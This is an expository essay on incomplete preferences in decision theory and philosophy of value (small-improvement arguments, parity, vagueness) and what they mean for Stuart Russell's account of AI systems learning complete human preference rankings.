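# Incomplete preferences: can people rank all possible futures, and can an AI tell when they cannot?

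## What does it mean to have a complete ranking of possible futures?

A person has incomplete preferences when, for some pair of options, they neither prefer one to the other nor regard the two as exactly equal. Decision theorists have known of this possibility since at least the 1950s. The standard theory of rational choice excludes it by assuming completeness, the axiom that a person faced with any two options either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Researchers now disagree about the axiom in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want, because some of the field's accounts of what people want depend on it.

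In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) gives one such account. If you could watch two films, each showing a life you might lead in so much detail that watching came close to living it, he claims that afterwards "you could say which you prefer, or express indifference." He uses this to explain a weaker claim, that an adult has roughly consistent preferences over future lives. But he repeats it word for word in his principles for safe machines, where it defines the preferences that the machine's only objective is to realize as far as it can. The machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are and learns about them from human behaviour.

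The films show a single life, but Russell means preferences to cover everything a person might care about, however far ahead, including how things go for other people. The person therefore compares two futures, each a complete course of events from now on.

He hedges the claim. He says it is perhaps stronger than he needs, since a machine that just has to avoid catastrophe only needs people to recognize a catastrophic future when they see it in detail. He calls preference an "idealization" that fails to match reality in several ways. He also grants that nobody could run the test. Real people choose between brief summaries such as "librarian" and "coal miner", each of which covers a range of possible futures.

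He also knows that people often cannot decide, and he has an explanation. Russell has never eaten durian, a fruit that some people find sublime and others compare to sewage, so he does not know whether he would like it. Looking at two positions in the board game Go, he may not know which he prefers, because he cannot work out where each one leads. A school-leaver torn between two careers suffers from both troubles at once, and from ordinary ignorance about the world besides. In all these cases there is something the person has not yet found out or worked out. A plot summary of the two films might leave you unsure, but "there is an answer to the actual question, based on who you are now". (In an endnote he allows for a person whose preferences have not yet formed, as a possible next step for his model.)

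The objection concerns a viewer who has watched both films in full and has nothing left to learn about them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes someone who can stay in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty, or emigrate to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The paper argues that such options can be good and bad in such different ways that it makes no sense to call one better. If so, the viewer may neither prefer one film nor consider the two equally good, and watching them again will not settle the matter.

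The durian example favors Russell's side because there is one thing to judge, the taste, and a mouthful is usually enough to tell whether you like it. The two sides disagree about whether living a whole life would settle a person's preference in the same way.

### Ties and gaps

A person *weakly prefers* X to Y, written X ≽ Y, when they like X at least as much as Y. The other preference relations can be defined from this one. For any pair, there are four possible cases, depending on whether X ≽ Y holds and whether Y ≽ X holds.

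| X ≽ Y? | Y ≽ X? | The person's attitude |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | strict preference for X |
| no | yes | strict preference for Y |
| yes | yes | indifference |
| no | no | preference gap |

Completeness is the axiom that for any two futures X and Y, a person finds X at least as good as Y (X ≽ Y), Y at least as good as X (Y ≽ X), or both. Transitivity is a separate axiom: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z. A person whose preferences satisfy both axioms has a total ranking, a single list from best to worst with ties allowed. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, note that researchers who model preferences usually assume such a ranking.

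Either axiom can fail without the other. Russell imagines a diner who prefers plain pizza to pineapple, sausage to plain, and pineapple to sausage. The diner has an answer for every pair, so their preferences over the three pizzas are complete, but they run in a circle. Russell says that no robot can satisfy these preferences, and that it should serve whatever part of the diner's preferences is consistent, such as a preference for any pizza over none. Someone with a preference gap has no answer for some pairs, but their preferences don't run in a circle.

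People say "I don't mind" or "I can't choose" about both ties and gaps, but the two differ when one of the options gets better. Suppose you are indifferent between X and Y, and someone improves X slightly, giving X+, which you strictly prefer to X. By transitivity, you weakly prefer X+ to Y, since X+ ≽ X and X ≽ Y. You cannot also weakly prefer Y to X+, because X ≽ Y and Y ≽ X+ would give X ≽ X+, which contradicts your strict preference for X+. So you strictly prefer X+ to Y. Any real improvement, however small, breaks a tie. If there is a gap between X and Y, the same improvement may leave X+ and Y unranked. Improving one option slightly to see whether you then prefer it to the other is called the small-improvement test.

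### Work abroad or stay near family

Suppose someone compares four futures by two standards, the quality of their work and their closeness to their family.

| Future | Work | Family |
|---|---|---|
| A: work abroad | 10 | 0 |
| B: stay near family | 0 | 10 |
| A+: work abroad, slightly improved | 11 | 1 |
| C: a compromise | 4 | 4 |

A+ might be the same job abroad with better colleagues and one more trip home each year. The person prefers one future to another only when both standards favour it. The two columns share no unit, so a 10 for work cannot be compared with a 10 for family. No two futures have the same score in either column, so the example does not need a rule for ties on one standard. The rule for preferring one future to another is established in the study of decisions with several criteria, where, as Cailloux and Destercke describe, analysts often take two rankings and keep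 only the comparisons on which both rankings agree.

Four futures make six pairs, and the rule ranks only one of them, placing A+ above A. The other five pairs are gaps. A and A+ are both better than B on work but worse on family. C is worse than A and A+ on work but better on family, and it is better than B on work but worse on family. The small-improvement test also correctly shows that A and B are not tied, because the person prefers A+ to A but does not prefer A+ to B.

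### One number for each future

Economists and AI researchers usually represent what a person wants by a utility function, which assigns a single number to each option. X ≽ Y exactly when the number for X is at least as large as the number for Y. Of any two real numbers, one is at least as large as the other. So if every future has a number, the utility function ranks every pair of futures, and the preferences it represents must be complete.

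Equal numbers cannot stand for a gap. In the example, A and B would get the same number, and so would A+ and B. A and A+ would then have the same number too, so the numbers would not show the person's one clear preference, which is for A+ over A.

Unequal numbers do no better. Add up the two scores and A gets 10, B gets 10, A+ gets 12 and C gets 8. This keeps A+ above A, but it also supplies answers for the other five pairs, such as a preference for A+ over B, which the person does not have. Count family double instead and B comes out on top with 20, ahead of A+ with 13, C with 12 and A with 10. Nothing in the person's preferences selects one weighting over the other. (Theorists who drop the axiom use a set of utility functions and read off a preference only where all of them agree.)

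The usual justification for utility numbers is a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. If a person's preferences, including preferences between gambles, satisfy certain axioms, the person chooses as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function. Completeness is one of those axioms, though popular accounts seldom dwell on it. Russell's *Human Compatible* illustrates the axioms with transitivity and a rule about preferring better odds of a better prize, and his *If We Succeed* (2022) again uses transitivity. Von Neumann and Morgenstern were open about assuming completeness. In a passage that Cailloux and Destercke quote, they ask the reader to accept "for the moment" a picture much like the film test, in which a person has "a clear intuition of preference" between any two imagined events.

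Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that utility functions are at best approximate representations of what people prefer. Russell, who himself calls preference an idealization, could accept this and still think the approximation is good.

An incomplete ranking within one person is a different problem from disagreement between people, though the two are easy to confuse. *Human-Compatible AI* reports an exchange about disagreement between Russell and Gardels, the editor of the magazine *Noema*. Gardels had argued that human cultures are too diverse for any single set of values to suit them all. Russell answered that nobody he knows in alignment wants to install a single set. A machine that maximized the sum of everyone's utilities would respect that diversity, following one group's preferences where its actions affected only that group and making trade-offs where they affected several. This seems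 a fair answer to Gardels, but the sum requires a utility function for every person, and the person choosing between A and B has no single one.

### What a gap is not

Two values are *incommensurable* when they lack a common unit of measure, but people may still be able to compare options that involve them. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) illustrates this with the Greek geometry from which the word comes. No unit goes a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal of a square, yet the diagonal is longer. The philosopher Ruth Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, similarly argues that one item can rank above another on a list of priorities even if no unit measures the distance between them, or can be better by an imprecise amount.

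She also imagines someone offered a thrilling job in a city far from their friends. If exciting work cannot make up for lost friendship, this person loses something either way. One choice may still be better overall, so a painful decision is poor evidence of a gap in the ranking.

Two options are *incomparable* with respect to some consideration when neither is better, they are not equal, and no other relation ranks them. Work abroad and life near family, for example, are comparable as regards work alone, where A wins by 10 to 0. Incomparability is a stronger claim than incommensurability, though some philosophers treat the two terms as synonyms. It is also stronger than the claim that neither option is better and they are not equal, because Chang has proposed a fourth relation, parity, that would make such options comparable. "Preference gap" is a more neutral term, since it describes the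 bottom row of the table above and leaves open what explains it.

What a person prefers is a fact about that person, whereas which future is better is a question about value. Someone may have no ranking of A and B even though B would be better for them, or may prefer A even though neither is better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, writers on preference had a version of the small-improvement argument in the 1950s, and philosophers of value took up a similar one in the 1980s. An argument that two careers are neither better, worse nor equal in value therefore doesn't bear directly on the claim made by Russell, who chose the word "preferences" over "values" to avoid moral judgments. Applying it to his claim requires a further premise, that people's preferences tend to follow their judgments about what is better, which is plausible enough for large decisions about how to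 live.

### Three separate questions

Whether people's preferences have gaps depends partly on what counts as a preference. Cailloux and Destercke count an attraction as a preference only if it holds steady over a reasonable time and under irrelevant changes of context. By that standard, a person who picks A on Monday and B on Tuesday, with nothing relevant changed, has a gap. Russell could say that the same person has a settled preference and acts on it badly. When the Go champion Lee Sedol lost to the program AlphaGo, he made at least one move that guaranteed his defeat, but that doesn't mean he wanted to lose.

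*Is it rational to have gaps?* Facts about people do not settle this question. Cailloux and Destercke give the example of a recruiter who studies their own past decisions, finds a bias against some social group, and wants a model of hiring that differs from those decisions. Gaps in a person's ranking might likewise be something careful thought ought to remove. But they might also remain after all the careful thought anyone could give them, and if so, an adviser who fills them in is making a mistake.

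*Can an observer detect gaps?* When someone has to choose between A and B, the choice alone doesn't show whether they preferred one, were indifferent or had a gap. An experimenter can let people answer that they cannot compare the options, or see whether they will pay a little to put off choosing. Cailloux and Destercke mention studies of both kinds. Russell says that if a preference made no difference to any choice a person might make, even a hypothetical one, it would probably be meaningless to say that it exists. Someone who accepts this and believes in gaps should be able to name a choice that a gap would alter. In the example, the obvious candidate is the choice between A+ and B. A person who was indifferent between A and B would always take A+, but a person with a gap might not.

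## Why think that some futures are neither better, worse nor equally good?

Philosophers who believe in gaps usually argue for them from the small-improvement test. The argument can be illustrated with three futures from the earlier example: A (work abroad), B (stay near family) and A+ (the same work abroad, slightly improved). It has four premises.

1. A is not better than B, and B is not better than A.
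2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If one option is better than a second, and the second is exactly as good as a third, then the first is better than the third.

Suppose A and B are equally good. A+ is better than A (premise 2), so A+ is better than B (premise 4). That contradicts premise 3, so A and B are not equally good. By premise 1, A is also neither better nor worse than B.

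If we replace "better than" with "preferred to" and "equally good" with "indifferent", the same steps show that a person has a preference gap between A and B. Premise 4 follows from the transitivity of weak preference. Some versions of the argument seem not to need transitivity. They suppose that A and B are equal and then swap one for the other in premise 3, which gives "A+ is not better than A" and contradicts premise 2. But Raleigh points out in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring* that a rule allowing equals to be swapped in any comparison already implies premise 4. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2024) prove in *Small amendment arguments* that the step from the first three premises to a gap is valid if and only if premise 4 holds for the three options.

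All the comparisons must also use the same standard, which Chang (2002) calls the covering consideration in *The Possibility of Parity*. For two jobs, it might be "goodness as a career". The standard can be a list, such as pay, interest and time for family, rather than a single quantity, provided the list stays the same throughout. If someone compared A with B by how happy each would make them, but A+ with B by what they owe their parents, no conclusion would follow from combining the two comparisons.

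### From virtue to the clarinet

The first three premises are true by stipulation in the four-future example, because the imagined person prefers one future to another only if it is better by both standards. The example shows that such preferences are possible, but not that anyone has them. To show that people do have them, philosophers have relied on cases that readers can judge for themselves.

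According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is a hint of the argument in the decision theorist Leonard Savage's work in 1954, and R. Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa. In a 1974 example quoted by Raleigh, the philosopher Ronald de Sousa described a woman who seems indifferent between her virtue and $1,000. She prefers $1,500 to $1,000, so she should also prefer $1,500 to her virtue, but she does not. De Sousa concluded that her virtue and the money were incomparable.

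De Sousa's argument was about preferences, and in the 1980s Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law and politics, applied it to judgments of value. His example is a person who could succeed either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and yet a slightly more successful legal career would not seem better than the musical one. Chang's version compares a corporate lawyer with a philosopher and adds $1,000 to the lawyer's salary.

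Raz called the possibility of such a one-sided improvement "the mark of incommensurability", by which he meant that neither option is better and the two are not equally good. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* (Rabinowicz 2009) quotes his caution that two options might be incommensurable even if every conceivable option better than one is also better than the other. So if a small improvement to one option fails to settle the comparison, the two were not equally good, but they may not have been equally good even if it does settle it.

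The choice facing Jean-Paul Sartre's student is probably the best-known candidate for a gap in a person's ranking. During the Second World War he could go to England and join the Free French Forces, or stay at home and help his mother to live. Suppose he judges neither course better. Making the crossing to England slightly safer would improve the first course, but it would hardly convince him to leave his mother. Making his mother a little more comfortable if he stays wouldn't settle the matter either. If the two courses had been equally good, either improvement would have been enough to decide it.

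Some other terrible choices may be between equally bad outcomes. In *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi camp makes a mother choose which of her two children will live. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong calls such dilemmas symmetrical because the same consideration supports both sides. In the student's case, different values support each side.

### Does the person just not know?

Donald Regan (1989) and Christopher Gowans (1994) objected that nobody can be sure of the judgments in these cases. Options as different as law and music are hard to compare, so perhaps people can reasonably say only "I don't know which is better". One career may in fact be better, or the two may be equal, in which case the improved legal career is better than the musical one and people have failed to see it. The case of Sartre's student is a weak reply to this objection, because he cannot know whether he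 will reach England or do any good there. Russell's films would remove that kind of ignorance, but someone who had watched both could still misjudge how they compare.

Chang replies with a cup of coffee and a cup of tea. You have tasted both. The coffee is sharp and pungent, the tea soothing and fragrant, and you find that neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant cup of the same tea would taste better than this one, but not better than the coffee. It is hard to see what you could be ignorant of here. The question is which drink tastes better *to you*, and on that you are the authority. (When the philosopher Jeff McMahan suggested that the taste of the coffee might fade from memory before you got to the tea, as had happened to him with whiskeys, Chang offered two dresses hanging side by side instead.)

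This complicates Russell's durian example. Even if you have just eaten both durian and a strong blue cheese, you may know that you like the durian without liking it more or less than the cheese.

An objector could concede the point about drinks but still object in the case of careers. People have no such authority over which career is better, or which life would make them happier. They have more authority over what they prefer, which is what Russell's claim is about, though he would say that they have not always worked out their preferences.

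For cases without first-person authority, Chang imagines a committee that has to decide which of two philosophers, Aye and Bea, has shown more talent in her writing so far. The members read everything, argue about it at length, collect opinions from around the world, and conclude that neither has shown more talent than the other. Chang argues that they have positive evidence for this, not just a lack of evidence that one is ahead. Anyone who insists that one must be ahead, or that the two are exactly level, has to explain why careful people so regularly make the same mistake.

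The objector might answer that the difference is too small for the committee to detect. That would explain premise 1, but not so easily premise 3. If Aye and Bea are almost level, one more good book by Aye should put her visibly ahead. If it doesn't, and there is still a hidden fact about who is ahead, then the committee has missed a difference larger than the one a good book makes. This is possible, but it becomes less plausible the more work the committee does.

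Chang also gives a version of the argument that does not rely on anyone's judgment of a particular pair. A legal career is better than a philosophical one if its salary is high enough, and worse if its salary is low enough. Suppose the salary rises from the low figure to the high one a dollar at a time. If a single dollar can never change the legal career from worse to better, then at some salary in between it must be neither.

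The two careers can't be exactly equal at that salary. If they were, fifty cents more would make the legal career better than the philosophical one, and fifty cents less would make it worse. A dollar would then make the difference between worse and better, which we assumed it could not. So at that salary the legal career is neither better, worse nor equally good. We can conclude this without knowing what the salary is.

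To resist, an objector has to say that there is an exact salary, perhaps one nobody could ever discover, at which the legal career draws level. That is a coherent thing to believe, but few people would have believed it before meeting the argument. (The dollar-by-dollar reasoning does resemble the old puzzle about how many grains make a heap. Chang denies that it works in the same way, while others take vagueness to be the right account of these cases.)

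Some philosophers doubt that there are such gaps in the ranking. The encyclopedia lists Forrester (2022) as a recent defender of the view that options which seem unranked may be comparable in ways we don't know about. It also cites Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2023), who argue from language that there are no gaps. One such argument is that, as a matter of logic, one of any two things is at least as tall as the other, one is at least as good as the other, and the same holds for every other comparative.

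### Blaming transitivity instead

Raleigh accepts that the argument is valid, but keeps the first three premises and assumes completeness instead of premise 4. Neither A nor B is better, so by completeness they are equally good. A+ is better than A but not better than B, so premise 4 is false. The judgments about the case therefore show only that completeness and premise 4 cannot both be true. According to Raleigh, rejecting completeness requires an independent reason to trust transitivity more, and most presentations of the argument do not give one. De Sousa at least showed his readers the alternative, first describing the woman's attitudes as a violation of the transitivity of indifference and then saying that he would prefer to call the options incomparable.

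In 2010, Johan Gustafsson and Nicolas Espinoza made the related objection that the argument's two main premises conflict, so nobody should accept both. Raleigh's reversal suggests how they could conflict. The reason to think a rational person can have the attitudes in the first three premises is that someone with those attitudes seems perfectly sensible. But if that person might be indifferent between A and B, then the more convincing the example is, the more reason it gives to doubt premise 4, which the argument needs to reach its conclusion.

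Erik Carlson replied in *The Small-Improvement Argument Rescued* (2011) that modifying one of the premises removes the conflict. Van Hees and colleagues have since shown how much weaker the transitivity assumption can be. They use a rule called Suzumura consistency, under which you do not strictly prefer Y to X if a chain of weak preferences leads from X to Y. Suppose you are indifferent between A and B. If you also weakly preferred B to A+, a chain would lead from A to A+, and the rule would forbid your strict preference for A+ over A. So you do not weakly prefer B to A+. By premise 3 you do not strictly prefer A+ to B either, which leaves a gap between them. There is therefore a gap either between A and B or between A+ and B, though the rule does not determine which. This will not persuade anyone determined to keep completeness, because for complete preferences the rule is equivalent to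 full transitivity.

Even so, Raleigh's reversal does not make a total ranking possible, because Van Hees and colleagues prove that nobody with the attitudes in the first three premises can have one. Someone with those attitudes can still have complete preferences, but the preferences cannot be fully transitive. Such a person might still have no circle of strict preferences and always have an option that they like no less than any other. They could even pass Russell's film test as he words it. But no utility function would fit their preferences, because they have no total ranking.

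There is also some reason to accept transitivity. Rabinowicz treats it as a conceptual truth that anything better than one of two equally good things is better than the other. Likewise, if someone is strictly indifferent between A and B and prefers A+ to A, they also prefer A+ to B. Someone who says they are indifferent between A and B but does not prefer A+ to B therefore seems to be using "indifferent" in a weaker sense. This is partly a point about words, but it still favors describing the person as having a gap in their preferences.

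### Would you sell a friend?

Raz has a separate argument for gaps, which does not involve small improvements. Most people would indignantly refuse a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Raz thinks that this refusal and indignation are part of what companionship is, given the social conventions that shape it. He says the same of friendship, so in his view someone who would exchange a friend for money has some other kind of relationship.

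*Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends* (Chang 2001) reconstructs Raz's argument for incomparability. Refusing the money expresses a high regard for your friend, and this regard must rest on some belief about how friendship and money compare. You can hardly believe that friendship is worth less than money, or exactly the same. Nor, according to Raz, can you believe that it is worth more, because then you would gladly pay money to acquire a friend, which people are not willing to do. You must therefore believe that the two cannot be compared. Raz concludes that only people with this belief are capable of having friends. On his view, someone who puts money above friends is incapable of friendship but has made no mistake. The incomparability therefore holds for people who take part in friendship and may not hold for anyone else.

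Chang's simplest objection is to lower the price. Judging that your friendship with Eve is worth more than a dollar surely doesn't disqualify you from being her friend, since any friend would judge this without hesitation. Incomparability is also symmetrical, so it is hard to see how believing that friendship and money are incomparable could express special regard for the friendship. When people call a great pianist's performance "incomparable", they mean that it is far better than the others. Believing that friendship is far better than money would explain the refusal and the indignation just as well.

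Chang suspects that people are unwilling to buy friends only because friends cannot be bought. A rich and lonely person who could give God a yacht in exchange for a shared past with a friend would do it, and should. Raz concedes that the behavior he describes could come from a ranking that puts avoiding a direct trade first, having the friend second and having the money third, but he replies that this ranking does not represent how people actually value these things. His argument therefore depends heavily on his account of what people believe, and Chang's dollar example counts against that account.

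Raz exempts choices like the one between A and B from his argument about selling friends. He notes that many people move away from a friend for a better-paid job, and that nobody is indignant at the suggestion that they might. He says work and companionship are both ingredients of a life, and individuals may strike their own balance between them. So even if he is right about selling friends, his argument gives little reason to expect a gap between working abroad and staying near family.

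### Mozart and a very bad painter

The most obvious reason to expect gaps in a ranking of futures is that people value things of different kinds. Liberty and equality, or duty and self-interest, may not reduce to any single value. If they don't, it is unclear what could settle how much of one makes up for a loss of the other.

Incommensurability between values does not by itself create gaps in the ranking of futures. The philosopher David Wiggins describes values as incommensurable when there is "no general way" in which they trade off across all the situations where they meet. Each conflict between them could still have a right answer. Henry Richardson calls this possibility weak commensurability: every conflict is settled by some value, though not always the same one. A gap exists only if there is a conflict that nothing settles. Regan denies that there are any such conflicts. He holds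 that of any two things specified in enough detail, either one is better or they are precisely equal in value.

In *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, Chang (1997) does not go as far as Regan, but she argues that a difference in kind cannot be enough to block comparison. Her example compares the creativity of Mozart, Michelangelo and Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad painter. Talentlessi's pictures have the same kinds of merit as Michelangelo's, such as technical skill, but very little of each. Mozart was plainly more creative than Talentlessi, so the difference between music and painting does not by itself make comparison impossible. If Mozart and Michelangelo cannot be ranked, the reason must be something more specific than the difference between their arts.

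Chang calls this a comparison between a *notable* example of a value and a *nominal* one. Her argument for parity, the relation she thinks holds between Mozart and Michelangelo, also starts from this comparison. The same method shows that two options can be comparable even when each has some advantage over the other. Driving to work is usually more reliable than taking the train, while the train avoids traffic. If the track is so bad that nobody can tell when the trains will arrive, driving is clearly the more relaxing way to commute, even though the train still avoids traffic.

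These cases count against the both-standards rule in the earlier example. Suppose a future D, a dreary job in a city where the person knows nobody, scores 1 for work and 0 for family, while B scores 0 for work and 10 for family. The rule leaves D and B unranked because D is one point ahead on work, but almost anyone who cared about both work and family would prefer B. The rule therefore produces too many gaps, so the five gaps among six pairs in the earlier example don't show how common gaps are in real preferences.

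Caring about only one thing doesn't guarantee a complete ranking either. The coffee and tea were an example, since only their taste was at issue. Chang takes from John Stuart Mill the idea that a single value can vary in quality as well as quantity. Lying in the sun and hearing long-awaited good news are both pleasures, but one is luxurious and the other sharp, and it isn't obvious that they can be ranked. More of a value also isn't always better, since a person can be too friendly.

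If the small-improvement argument is sound, there are pairs of options in which neither option is better and the two are not equally good. One such pair is enough to refute completeness. But the argument gives no reason to think that most pairs are like this, and Chang's dollar-by-dollar version starts from pairs in which one option is better. The legal career is better than the philosophical one at a high enough salary and worse at a low enough salary, and the unranked cases lie between. They might cover a few thousand dollars of salary, or most of the offers a lawyer would ever get.

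## Is the gap incomparability, parity or vagueness?

The legal and philosophical careers are hard to compare over some range of salaries, and philosophers disagree about how the two are related within that range. Andersson and Herlitz describe three views in *Value Incommensurability*. Joseph Raz thinks the two careers are incomparable. Chang and Wlodek Rabinowicz think they stand in some relation other than better, worse or equal. John Broome thinks it is indeterminate which of those three usual relations holds.

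Raz, Chang and Rabinowicz therefore hold that "the legal career is better" is false throughout the range. Broome holds that it is neither true nor false, like "he is bald" said of a man with thinning hair.

### From Talentlessi to Michelangelo

Chang calls two things comparable if some *positive* relation holds between them, meaning one that describes how they are related. "Better than" is positive, but "not worse than" isn't, because it only rules out a relation. This definition doesn't limit the positive relations to better, worse and equal. Chang suspects that nearly everyone has overlooked a fourth, parity, just as someone who had only ever thought about better and worse would overlook equality. Her case for parity is called the chaining argument.

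1. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and they are not equally creative. (This relies on the small-improvement argument.)
2. Imagine a row of artists that begins with the hopeless Talentlessi and ends with Michelangelo. Each is slightly better than the one before in a single respect and exactly like him in every other.
3. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, since he is more creative.
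4. If two very different things are comparable, a small change to one of them in a single respect cannot make them incomparable.
5. So Mozart is comparable with the second artist in the row, therefore with the third, and so on up to Michelangelo.
6. Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, yet none of the three usual relations holds between them. There must be a fourth relation, parity.

Critics reject step 4. It resembles the claim that a heap is still a heap after you remove one grain, which seems true of every grain but leads to absurdity if you apply it often enough. Someone who thinks Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable can say that comparability fades out along the row, at no exact point. Chang answers that some sound arguments have the same form (if n is a natural number, so is n + 1). She adds that comparability, unlike baldness, doesn't seem to come in degrees, though she isn't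 sure this is decisive.

She also finds step 4 very hard to disbelieve. If there is some difference in creativity between Mozart and a minor artist, it is hard to see how making that artist slightly more skilled could leave no difference at all, not even a difference of zero. But Mozart is more creative than Talentlessi and not more creative than Michelangelo, and each artist in the row between them differs only slightly from the next. So on any view, a small change somewhere in the row ends Mozart's superiority, and it is not obvious why it can't also end comparability there.

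Chang accepts that step 4 fails when a fixed rule, rather than a weighing of considerations, determines what counts as better. The both-standards rule for A (work abroad) and B (stay near family) is such a rule. If A's work score stays at 10 and its family score rises from 0, the two futures remain unranked until a small step takes the family score past 10 and makes A better. If that rule alone determined how A and B compare, the chaining argument could not show that they are on a par. The argument applies only if work and family can be weighed against each other, as they probably can for most people, at least roughly.

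A long series of small changes can also introduce a new consideration. If a lawyer's salary rises in small steps from $82,000 to $515,600, the lawyer at some point becomes rich, which may itself affect the comparison. Chang replies that she needs only one series that introduces no new consideration, and the series of artists seems to be one.

### Does the range have sharp edges?

In 1997 Broome argued that if "better than" is vague, there are no true gaps. Suppose that in the middle of the range of salaries it is false that either career is better. As the lawyer's salary rises from there, no single dollar should make the legal career better. So there should be some salaries at which it is false that the philosophical career is better, but neither true nor false that the legal career is.

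Broome's *collapsing principle* rules out such a stretch. *The case for comparability* (Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl, 2022) states it roughly like this: if Y is not better than X, and it is not definitely false that X is better than Y, then X is better than Y. The idea is that X then has some advantage over Y, and even the slightest advantage makes one thing better than another. By this principle the legal career is better all along the stretch, so the stretch collapses and the true gaps end at an exact dollar. Broome finds this impossible to believe. He concludes that the middle of the range contains no true gaps, only borderline cases, in which neither "the legal career is better" nor "the philosophical career is better" is false.

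Dorr and colleagues agree with Broome that hard cases are vague, but they give a counterexample to his collapsing principle. A sculptor is enlarging a bronze statue by soldering a crown onto it. Halfway through, it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that the crown is part of the statue. It is definitely false that the old bronze weighs more than the statue, but not definitely false that the statue weighs more than the old bronze. By the collapsing principle, the statue weighs more. But by the same reasoning, the statue weighs less than the old bronze and the crown together. It would then have to include only part of the crown, which is absurd. Several philosophers have tried to repair the principle, but the repaired versions are also controversial.

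Without the principle, vague boundaries are no evidence against true incomparability. *The Case for Incomparability*, a draft reply to Dorr and colleagues, points out that "incomparable" could itself be vague. "Bald" is vague, yet some men are definitely bald. Similarly, two careers might be definitely incomparable at one salary, while at a salary $10,000 lower it is unclear whether they are incomparable.

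### One vague ranking as many precise ones

A common model of a vague ranking is a set of total rankings, each of which makes "better" precise in an admissible way. A comparison is definitely true if it holds in all of them, definitely false if it holds in none, and otherwise indeterminate. Suppose there are three admissible ways to weigh work against family in the earlier example of four futures.

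| Weighting | Resulting ranking, with total scores |
|---|---|
| Work counts double | A+ (23), A (20), C (12), B (10) |
| Both count equally | A+ (12), A and B (10 each), C (8) |
| Family counts double | B (20), A+ (13), C (12), A (10) |

A+ ranks above both A and C in every ranking, so it is definitely better than either. The other four pairs are indeterminate. This result is more plausible than that of the both-standards rule, which left A+ and C unranked. The dreary job in a strange city also ranks below B on all three weightings.

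In each ranking, A is better than B, worse than B or exactly equal to B. So it is definitely true that one of the three relations holds, but it is not definite which one.

The table also shows where the small-improvement argument goes wrong if hard cases are vague. "Neither A nor B is better" is true only when the standards count equally, and "A+ is not better than B" is true only when family counts double. Each premise is tempting because it is not definitely false. But no ranking makes all the premises true, so it is definitely false that they are all true. Dorr and colleagues say the same of such arguments generally.

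Dorr and colleagues think that people who say "neither is better, and they aren't equal" mean that neither is *definitely* better and that the two aren't *definitely* equal, much as someone might say that a man is not bald but not *not* bald either. They add that the small-improvement argument would rule out some ordinary remarks. For example, the chair of a hiring committee says that two candidates have equally good CVs. A pedant objects that if one of them had taught one more class, that CV would have been slightly better, so the two weren't equal before. The pedant has switched to a stricter standard of equality than the chair's, and Dorr and colleagues suspect that the small-improvement argument involves a similar switch.

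People who believe in true gaps can use the same set of rankings, and decision theorists who drop the completeness axiom use a very similar model. So we can't use the model to decide between the two views. The two views differ on claims like "A+ is better than B", which are indeterminate if the ranking is vague and false if there is a true gap.

Chang thinks that people may resolve borderline cases arbitrarily, but not hard cases. Suppose Jack and Jill each have to put Herbert, a borderline case of baldness, in a pile marked "bald" or a pile marked "not bald", and nothing depends on the result. Jack may as well toss a coin, and if Jill picks the other pile, they don't really disagree. If they instead have to sort the claim that Mozart is more creative than Michelangelo, tossing a coin no longer seems appropriate, and if they choose different piles, they have something to argue about. The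 same seems true of the weightings in the table, since whether family should count double is a serious question.

Dorr and colleagues reply that this is too narrow a view of vagueness. "Good career" is surely vague, but people can disagree about where to draw the line for a good career just as seriously as about which of two careers is better. Chang allows for a kind of vagueness in which borderline cases stay open to argument, but she says her opponents would have to explain what it is. If they did, the result might look much like parity.

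*The Case for Incomparability* makes a different objection. Grey lies between black and white, so no shade can be on both the border of black and grey and the border of grey and white. But if it is vague whether the comedian Richard Pryor was funnier than George Carlin, less funny or equally funny, then Pryor seems to be on both the border of "funnier" and "equally funny" and the border of "equally funny" and "less funny". That would leave no room between the borders for anyone to be definitely as funny as Carlin.

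The many-rankings model has an answer to this objection. Herbert has a definite number of hairs, and only the cut-off for "bald" is unclear. In Pryor's case the scale itself is unclear, because nobody has settled how much wit counts against stage presence. Pryor ranks above Carlin on some weightings and below him on others, but a comedian who matched Carlin in every respect would definitely be as funny as him on any weighting. The objection does show that hard comparisons are not vague in quite the way that "bald" is.

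### When opposite preferences are both permissible

Rabinowicz also uses a set of rankings, but his are the preference rankings that it is permissible to have. One option is better than another if everyone is required to prefer it, and two options are equally good if everyone is required to be indifferent between them. Two options are *on a par* if it is permissible to prefer the first and also permissible to prefer the second. He reserves "incomparable" for pairs where neither a preference nor indifference is permissible.

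Suppose the three rankings in the table are the permissible ones. One person may prefer A to B and another B to A without either making a mistake, so on Rabinowicz's definition A and B are on a par. Everyone has to prefer A+ to A, but people may still rank A+ and B differently. A small improvement therefore need not end parity, as seems to happen in the small-improvement cases. Rabinowicz's parity is also less mysterious than Chang's, since he defines it using ordinary preferences.

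Rabinowicz's analysis separates value from preference more sharply than the other views do. Two futures can be on a par in his sense even if everyone who compares them has a clear preference. Russell could accept that A and B are on a par in value and still hold that each viewer has a complete ranking after watching the films. Parity in this sense is therefore no evidence that anyone has a preference gap.

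Dorr and colleagues object that the analysis breaks a rule about the word "better". Suppose only the first two rankings in the table are permissible. Everyone must then either prefer A to B or be indifferent, so A is at least as good as B, and B is not at least as good as A. Normally that would make A better, but on this analysis it isn't, because indifference is also permissible. Rabinowicz seems willing to accept this. He and Alan Hájek have suggested that the analysis could usefully replace the everyday notion of "better" even if it doesn't capture what the word means.

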